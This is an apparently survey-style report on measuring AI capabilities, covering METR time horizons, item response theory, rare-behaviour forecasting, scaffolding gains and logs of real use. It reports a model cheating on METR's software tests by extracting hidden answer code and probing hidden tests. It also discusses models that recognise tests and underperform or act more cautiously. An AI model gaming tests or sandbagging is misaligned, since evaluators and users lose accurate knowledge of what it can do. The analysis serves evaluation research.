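The calculation below uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, as an example. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to a second-hand report in Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). The calculation treats 16 hours as exact, although it is a lower bound.

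β = ln 4 / ln(960 min / 186 min) = 1.386 / 1.641 ≈ 0.845

Pr(success at 8 hours) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.845 × ln(16/8))) ≈ 0.64

The model would succeed in about 64% of attempts at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The lower bound matters little here, because if the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the result would be about 69%.

The curve is much less reliable at high success rates. Extending it to a 99% chance of success gives a horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on a few broken tasks.

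The 64% success rate for eight-hour tasks is an average, and the chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. For example, METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeatedly gives it the same kind of task may therefore see almost constant success or almost constant failure.

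The horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take people. People often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knows the code might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much time horizons depend on choices in the analysis. The largest source of uncertainty is the selection of tasks, which often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. The shape of the fitted curve also has odd effects. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell because a few failures on very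 easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

A handful of tasks can also change the result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few optimisation tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate.

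The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The times recorded for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

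### Rating what a task demands

A time horizon reduces difficulty to one quantity, but two tasks that each take an hour may require quite different abilities. *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method Microsoft developed with several partner institutions. It rates each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Some scales cover general abilities such as attention and reasoning, others cover areas of knowledge, and one covers how common the task is on the internet. A simple mathematics question might get 1 for formal knowledge, and one that needs advanced expertise 5. AI models can apply the rating instructions, so the method can handle large numbers of tasks.

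The researchers rated 16,000 examples from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand and recorded the level at which success was 50%. This gives each model a profile of 18 numbers. A separate program compares the demands of a new task with what the model can do and predicts success or failure.

Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, both now old, will succeed on a task, and says this beat traditional methods. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because if a model succeeds on 80% of the tasks, a program that always predicts success will be right 80% of the time.

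The main advantage over item response theory is that a new task's difficulty can be estimated before any model has tried it. Demand ratings might therefore be used to warn users before a system attempts a request. But the method assumes that the 18 scales cover everything that makes tasks hard, and that the difficulty is visible in the task description. A request to fix a small bug may get low ratings even if the cause lies deep in a badly documented program.

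Demand ratings also help show what a benchmark actually tests. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning, but the ratings showed that it also requires specialised knowledge and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, contained only questions of medium difficulty.

### Ordered bands

Governments and companies often want a coarser measure than test results, such as a level from 1 to 5. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has built nine such scales for abilities including language, social interaction and creativity. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says that level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as web search, and level 5 matches all aspects of the corresponding human ability. Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists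 helped build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

AI reaches an OECD level when its performance at that level is "robust and reliable". Formal tests exist mainly for the middle levels, so experts judge the rest from whatever evidence is available. The ratings describe the best that AI in general can do, and a particular system may lack some of the abilities at its level. The OECD completed the first ratings in November 2024 and planned an update for early 2026. Ratings of this kind can inform discussions about jobs or schooling, but an operator can't use them to find out whether a particular service has changed.

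Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a more mechanical way to assign a capability level to a single system. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The system's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

The same test results can give very different capability levels depending on the success threshold. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of attempts at level 1, then 70%, 30%, 12% and 0% at levels 2 to 5. It is at level 4 with a 10% threshold but only level 1 with an 80% threshold. Irregular's 10% threshold suits an assessment of cyberattacks, where one success may be enough. An 80% threshold would suit an operator whose customers get one attempt, and it is closer to what the OECD means by reliable performance.

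### Testing with fewer questions

If evaluators want to measure a system every week, they can't give it tens of thousands of questions each time. Item response theory indicates which questions they can leave out. The *information* a question provides about ability is:

I = a² p (1 − p)

Here p is the system's chance of answering a question correctly. Information is highest at p = 0.5, because the result is then hardest to predict. With a = 1, a question provides 0.25 units of information at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at p = 0.95. Information adds up over independent questions, and the standard error of an unbiased ability estimate is at least 1 divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen questions at p = 0.5 could therefore reduce the standard error to 0.5 units of ability, while sixteen at p = 0.95 could reduce it only to about 1.15.

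An *adaptive test* uses this formula to choose each question once the system has answered the previous one, so the questions get harder if the system keeps succeeding and easier if it keeps failing. Hofmann et al. and Li et al. applied this method to language models in 2025. Another approach is to choose a small representative set of questions once and give it to every system. tinyBenchmarks did this in 2024 by grouping questions according to which models answered them correctly.

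Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, measured how well a short adaptive test predicts scores on tasks outside the test. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions and repeatedly set aside ten models to treat as new. After 16 questions, their method predicted a new model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Asking eight times as many questions (128) reduced the error by roughly one point, to below 6.

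Questions also differ greatly in cost. For example, a question about errors in data tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each question's information by the number of tokens it was likely to use. This reduced the tokens needed to reach an average error of 7 points by about 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000.

An average error of 7 points is small enough to place a new model roughly, but it would hide most of the changes that users of a service might care about. The main analysis left out reasoning models because of their cost and extra settings, although a preliminary check suggested that the results would apply to them too. Krumdick and colleagues chose the "new" models at random, not by release date, so the experiment is weak evidence that question difficulties estimated on one generation of models will hold for the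 next.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the best score that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of training compute. By testing fewer, carefully chosen models, they recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, and about 5% on some tasks. This helps to track the whole field, but it doesn't make it cheaper to estimate the capability of one particular system.

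A benchmark whose questions are all about equally difficult measures ability well only near one point on the ability scale, and no method of selecting questions can fix this. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found very narrow ranges of difficulty in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.29 on that scale.

### When the hard tasks run out

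*A benchmark is a sensor* explains a trade-off in benchmark design. With a fixed number of questions, designers can measure a narrow range of ability precisely by choosing questions of similar difficulty, or cover a wide range with noisy measurements throughout by varying the difficulty. Long tasks are expensive to build and to time with human experts, so benchmarks usually have the fewest tasks at the hard end of the range.

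Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI also has too few long hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Evaluators can't locate the task length at which success falls to 80% without tasks that the model sometimes fails.

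AISI gets those failures by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps successive models comparable, but it also shortens the horizons.

Cheating makes the shortage of hard tasks worse. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

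| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody observed. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for the wrong skill. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR adds that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between the three values may come from that wording.

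METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### One number or several

A single scale can't rank every test-taker. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore scores people and models on four abilities: solving new puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering older types of benchmark question. The leading models score above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning but below human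 experts on puzzles.

Estimating the extra abilities requires more data than anyone has. Scores exist for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and at first, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. To make the results consistent, the analysts added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. The data can override this assumption, but it still makes the method awkward for checking whether a new release has become worse. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently.

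Models also differ in ways that an overall score conceals. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the combinations of benchmarks that best explain differences between models. One general component explained about half of the variation. A much smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models did relatively well on tasks that involve operating software and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. An operator who needs a model to read diagrams could easily choose the wrong one by relying on the overall score.

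Still, a single number summarizes benchmark results fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject. Ho and colleagues report that their index, together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The index also predicts METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks do. Even the method of Krumdick and colleagues, which allows for several abilities, treats every question as depending partly on one general ability.

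Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. A 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this raises the correlations. The index is therefore much more convincing as a measure of progress between generations than as a way to choose between two current models with similar scores.

The size of a gap on the index is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. This seems right, because stretching one part of the ability scale and changing the shape of the curve to match would leave every predicted score the same. The benchmark results alone therefore can't establish that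 the two rises are equal.

Irregular accepts that a single number loses detail but defends using one because anyone deciding whether a system needs stronger safeguards has to set a threshold. How well a single number tracks a deployed system depends largely on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. It takes the distinct pattern of the Claude models as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. If that is correct, an update could damage a system's vision while leaving its coding intact, and an index based mainly on text and code would barely change.

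## Why is open-ended use hard to characterise?

A capability level summarises results on tasks that an evaluator chose, but people who use a general assistant choose their own. They ask it to check a lease, plan a chemistry lesson or find the fault in a program written after the tests were. Nobody can list these requests in advance, so every claim about open-ended use goes beyond the tasks tested.

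### Averages and guarantees

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a finite set of tests can support a claim about a system's capability. They define a capability relative to a *task family*, the whole set of tasks the claim covers. The claim may be about average performance on a known mix of tasks, or it may be a guarantee that holds across many different settings.

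A model's average success rate on a known mix of tasks is fairly easy to estimate. If an evaluator draws tasks at random from that mix, the error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, however the model works internally. About 400 tasks are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the estimate applies only to that mix. A model that correctly answers 90% of the questions from a bank's customers may do much worse on questions from a hospital's patients.

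Suppose the evaluator wants an accurate estimate for the bank, the hospital and 998 other organisations at once. If no two of them send the same requests, there is no shortcut, and the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of settings, *m*:

n ≥ c · m / ε²

Here ε is the margin of error and c is a constant. Looking only for the setting where the model does worst takes no less work, because the evaluator doesn't know which one it is.

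The position improves if the organisations send many of the same requests in different proportions. The evaluator can then draw one shared sample and reweight it. If a type of request makes up 2% of the sample but 6% of the hospital's traffic, each result of that type counts three times in the hospital's estimate. Wu and colleagues show that the following number of tests is enough:

n = C · (1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

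C is another constant, and δ is the accepted chance that some estimate misses by more than ε. V measures how badly the best shared sample fits the setting it fits worst, and is zero if all the settings are identical. With δ at 5% and V unchanged, going from 10 settings to 1,000 less than doubles the number of tests, compared with a hundredfold increase if the settings don't overlap at all.

These results assume that the evaluator knows every setting and how common each request is in it. An operator with a few well-understood groups of customers might come close to knowing this, but the provider of a general assistant can't.

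It is much harder to guarantee that a system *always* follows a rule. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two 32-bit numbers. Suppose a system adds nearly all of these pairs correctly but fails on one unbroken run of 4.6 billion, and nobody knows where the run is. An evaluator who tests a billion pairs has at most about a one in four chance of finding any error. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Their result holds even if the evaluator asks more questions than it would take to describe the circuit completely. They expect something similar for neural networks but haven't proved it.

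The system in the example fails on about one random pair in four billion, which few users would ever notice. The missing guarantee matters mainly when an attacker searches for the failures, or when somebody's work happens to involve the inputs that trigger them. Some kinds of system make errors that are easy to find. A parity function, for instance, reports whether an odd number of certain inputs are switched on. An incorrect one disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests will miss the error only about once in a thousand times. Errors in language models are not guaranteed to be this easy to find. In METR's results, GPT-5 always completed some tasks and always failed others of similar length, which suggests that language models' failures cluster.

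### Rare successes

Even if the test tasks perfectly represent real use, a small test can miss things that happen often in service. Suppose a system fails all of 100 independent tests. The highest success rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. If it is 1 in 10,000, 100 tests will produce no successes 99% of the time, but a service that receives a million such requests a day will still produce about 100 successes daily. An evaluator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

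Researchers have tried to forecast rare results from samples of a practical size. Most of this work concerns harmful behaviour, but the same statistics apply to rare successes at difficult tasks.

One approach predicts how many tasks a system will solve if it makes many attempts at each. The average success rate alone can't settle this. If every task in a set has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. If one task in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but extra attempts add nothing. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how success rates are spread across the tasks. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the observed successes and failures, and then calculate:

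pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

E means the average over that distribution. With parameters 1 and 99, the distribution has a mean of 1%, and the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each task will solve about 50% of the tasks.

Results after many attempts depend almost entirely on the hardest tasks, so the method uses most of its test attempts on them. Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts at each problem. Using only 10,000 attempts across all problems, the method came much closer to the true results than earlier methods, which often extended a straight line on a logarithmic plot. But it assumes that attempts are independent and that each task has a fixed success rate. These assumptions don't hold for agents that learn from error messages or attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal, and these are the systems and people most likely to make many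 attempts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use information that a pass-or-fail result throws away. A request that fails once may still have a small chance of working, which they call its *elicitation probability*. They estimate this probability for each request in a test set and look at how the highest value grows as the set gets larger. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase:

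| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer could test 1,000 requests, get no harmful answers, and still predict from the results that a set of 100,000 would probably include at least one request that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 tries.

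Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now old. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to judge whether to expect a problem, but not how often to expect it. The forecasts also depend on the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate.

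A more serious weakness is the assumption that test requests and real requests come from the same source. Open-ended use is likely to include rare kinds of input that the test set lacks, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast will then tend to be too low.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare responses in stages. Their method generates prompts by a known random process, keeps those that produced the most extreme responses, and searches nearby for prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. It then repeats this from the new set. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and a fifth of the last set passes the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They used the method to look for extremely long responses in ten open-weight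 models, as well as in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also looked for endless repetition in the open-weight models. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations.

The estimate describes the prompts that the random process generates, which are strings of tokens, not samples of what people write. A different process gives a different probability for the same model. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. Williams and colleagues (2026) get much closer to actual use by replaying real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but this method also becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

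### Systems that the developer never tested

A developer tests a model with its own tools and budgets. After release, other people connect the model to different ones. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains*, divide the resulting improvements into three kinds:

- *Inference gain* comes from spending more compute while the model works on a task.
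- *Systems gain* comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents, or extra training for a narrow purpose.
- *Asset gain* comes from combining the model with something that its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's expertise.

Inference gain can let a smaller model match a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that made a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. Both models are now old. Inference gain is also the easiest of the three gains to forecast, because success often rises fairly smoothly with the token budget.

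Systems gain is harder to predict because it depends on other people's ideas. In 2024, Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger in a system called Big Sleep, which became the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Several outside teams have since built their own systems for finding software vulnerabilities. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code. Building a good scaffold costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy a published design. Goemans and colleagues add that simple tools help less as models improve, but complex systems may help more. Tests of an older model may therefore understate what people can build around a newer one.

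GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, which shows how large a systems gain can be. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day for the same model, so training cannot explain the gap. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, its provider's memory features also roughly halved the tokens it used.

ARC Prize tried a third arrangement, an outside research harness called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a navigation program, then programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A tester who lists the tools available at the start would miss the ones the model writes later.

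Asset gain is the hardest to measure from outside, because developers can't test a model with data they aren't allowed to see. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have, but they acknowledge that the size of the gain from secret assets is mostly unknown. Asset gain also matters for fewer people, since only those who hold the assets can use them.

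One objection is that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that the best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that improvements outside the model make more capability widely accessible, so more people can achieve dangerous results even if the best models remain the most capable. They want whole systems to be tested as well as models.

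The ARC-AGI-3 results give the objection some support. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, while Astra, with similar features, scored above 96% at every effort setting. The two results come from different sets of games, so the comparison is loose, but better memory clearly did not bring Sol up to Astra's level. The reply from Goemans and colleagues is a good one when the question is how many people can do harm. For measurement, a simpler reply is that even if the base model sets a limit, an evaluator doesn't know where it is. Anyone who had seen only the 62.7% result would have had no reason to think the limit was close to 100%.

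### What lasts from one session to the next

Most capability tests assume that the system stays the same during and after the test. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computation that improves a single answer from learning that remains available later. A model may reason for an hour without changing, but if it saves what it worked out, the next session starts with that information.

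| Mechanism | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reasoning or sampling | The current answer | Until the answer is finished |
| Context window | The text available to the model | Until the session ends or the text drops out |
| Memory store | Saved facts, notes and past exchanges | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes it |
| Skill library | Saved programs and procedures | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes it |
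| Rule files and standing instructions | How the agent is supposed to work | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes them |
| Weight updates in service | The model itself | Until later training overwrites them |

Voyager, a research agent, writes short programs while exploring its environment, stores the useful ones in a skill library, and combines them to handle new tasks. The underlying model doesn't change, but the agent can do more after a week than on its first day. Programmers get a similar effect by hand when they keep a file of project rules for a coding assistant and add to it after each mistake.

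Saved information can also make a system worse. Hou and colleagues describe how a summary may record what an agent did but not why, so that a later session undoes an improvement. But their survey covers research methods and doesn't measure how much ordinary products gain or lose through use.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes memory from weight updates. An operator can delete a document from which a system retrieves something harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove something harmful that the model has learned through changes to its weights. Weight updates can also damage existing abilities, known as *catastrophic forgetting*, and might weaken safety training in the same way.

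The post's example is a coding assistant that learns from its users. Developers occasionally push back when it refuses a request, usually for legitimate reasons. Over thousands of interactions, the assistant learns to refuse less, although nobody intended this. The original test of its refusals then no longer describes its behaviour. Frequent re-testing might not solve the problem, because the assistant could also learn from the tests. According to the post, learning of this kind had not reached frontier models at scale as of January 2026, and its author thought it was still some way off.

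Memory, skill libraries and rule files already work with frozen weights. Whether a change is stored in memory or in weights matters a great deal for undoing it, but much less for measuring a deployed system, whose capability depends on both. An evaluator who starts every test with an empty memory measures what a new customer gets. Two customers who have used the same service for a year may have systems with quite different abilities, so a published score would have to specify a history of use to describe either system.

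### Passing the test and finishing the work

Test designers need tasks that a computer can grade, which excludes much of what people care about. ARC Prize says even its interactive games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much this matters for programming. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from open-source software projects. A model submits a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change resolves the issue. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would accept them. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

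Reviewers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The reviewers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. Even when METR lowered the standard to count any change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, scores were still about half those from the automated tests.

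METR does not conclude that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also could not run the usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

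The study also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This result is much weaker, because the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

An operator can't predict how useful a model will be by subtracting 24 points from its benchmark score, because the gap depends on the project, the instructions and how much revision the operator is willing to pay for. But a company that accepted every change that passed its tests would probably let in a lot of code that its own programmers would reject.

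### When a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Test questions often use a formal style, an artificial setting or an unusually neat problem, any of which may reveal the test. A model might then be more cautious than it is with ordinary users, hold back an ability, or try harder.

The effect on an estimate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test and 20% when it does, and it recognises half of the test tasks:

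measured success = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

Suppose a model recognises a test and underperforms, scoring 40% on tasks where users get 60%. A larger test would narrow the error bar around 40%, making the wrong figure look more certain. The gap is a systematic shift, like those in Jo and Wilson's statistical model of test scores, and the evaluator can't correct for it without knowing how often the model recognised the test and how it responded. If the model is instead more careful under test, its capability score may be accurate while its safety score overstates how safely it behaves in use.

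More realistic test material reduces the problem. Williams and colleagues say that replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test. Tests of rare and dangerous abilities are harder to disguise, since few real conversations resemble them.

### A narrower question

Goemans and colleagues say the absolute limit of a model's capability is increasingly hard to determine. They report that developers are turning to the narrower question of what an actor with given resources can obtain from the model in a given time.

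An evaluator can at least approximate the chance that attackers with a given budget will succeed. A small group with $10,000 to spend on compute in one month could afford about 1,000 runs at about $10 each, the average cost in AISI's hacking tests. If each run had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the group would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who made only 100 runs would see no successes about 90% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence that the group would fail. The evaluator would need either a larger test or a forecast.

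The actor's skills and assets matter as much as the money. A group that can build a better scaffold than the evaluator's is more likely to succeed on each run, and a government with secret data may be able to attempt things that no outside tester can reproduce. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may still not anticipate everything people will get from its model. Evaluation results also go out of date when someone publishes a better technique, which is one reason to test again after release.

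The same question applies to ordinary use. An operator can describe a customer who has ten minutes, makes one attempt with the product's standard tools, and can't tell a good answer from a plausible one. The system may achieve far less for that customer than for the attackers, and the operator can measure the difference by testing under the customer's conditions.

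## What can records of real use show?

A provider may already hold records of what its customers asked for and what they got, so it doesn't have to guess at the conditions they work in. These records include tasks that no test designer would have thought of, done in the configurations people actually use. But they have no answer key and cover only what people chose to ask, so an analyst estimating capability from them has to judge whether each attempt succeeded and allow for that selection.

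### One pipeline, step by step

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models. For the January edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) estimated success rates as follows:

1. It drew one million random conversations from Claude.ai, its chat application, and one million records from its API, through which other companies' software calls the model. Both samples covered 13 to 20 November 2025.
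2. An automated system analysed the transcripts and gave researchers only totals. It left out small groups, such as a task in one country with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched each record to a work task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and estimated how long a person would need without AI.
4. The same model judged whether Claude had completed the task.
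5. Anthropic averaged success and human time for each type of task, then fitted a straight line relating the two.

Anthropic checked the chat classifiers against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic examples. Answers to a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than answers to an elaborate one. Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy", meaning the measures can show which values are higher or lower but aren't exact.

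Claude succeeded in 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records. In chat, it completed 78% of requests for help with everyday life but 61% of software development requests. In the API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. Success declined more slowly in chat, where the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours if extended beyond the data.

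The API line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, which seems late given that the average API task would take a person 1.7 hours and 49% succeed. Presumably the line gives rare types of task as much weight as common ones, such as fixing software. If so, 3.5 hours doesn't describe typical API traffic.

### Why logs and tests disagree

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after Anthropic took its sample. The 19-hour figure for chat therefore looks far too high for the models of the time.

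Some of the gap exists because a chat user can break a long job into pieces and correct mistakes along the way, while METR's agents work alone. An API record contains a single reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so the judge may get only one step of the work.

The two studies also measure task length differently. METR timed people where it could, while Anthropic relied on Claude's estimates. Random errors in those estimates would flatten the fitted line and overstate the task length at which success falls to 50%. If the line for chat passes near the overall averages (67% success and 3.1 hours), success falls by only about one percentage point per hour of task length. If success fell by two points per hour instead, it would reach 50% at about 12 hours.

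Anthropic itself stresses selection: METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, while users choose which ones to bring. Suppose a company's staff have 100 easy tasks, on which a system succeeds 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it succeeds 30% of the time. They soon learn what works, and bring all the easy tasks but only 20 of the hard ones. Apparent success rises at each step:

| What happens | Successes counted | Attempts on record | Apparent success |
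|---|---|---|---|
| A tester assigns every task | 120 | 200 | 60% |
| Staff bring 100 easy and 20 hard tasks | 96 | 120 | 80% |
| Staff accept half of the 24 wrong results, and the judge believes them | 108 | 120 | 90% |
| Half of the 12 remaining failures never reach the records | 108 | 114 | 95% |

Now suppose a new model succeeds on 95% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and the staff respond by bringing it all 200. It completes 145, so the true success rate on the tasks staff bring falls from 80% to 72.5%, even though the system has improved at both kinds. Anthropic warns of the same effect in its own data.

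In this example, an analyst who could sort the records into easy and hard tasks would recover the underlying rates. The categories in real data are much broader. The most common one in Anthropic's data, modifying software to correct errors, covers everything from a typo to a fault that takes days to find.

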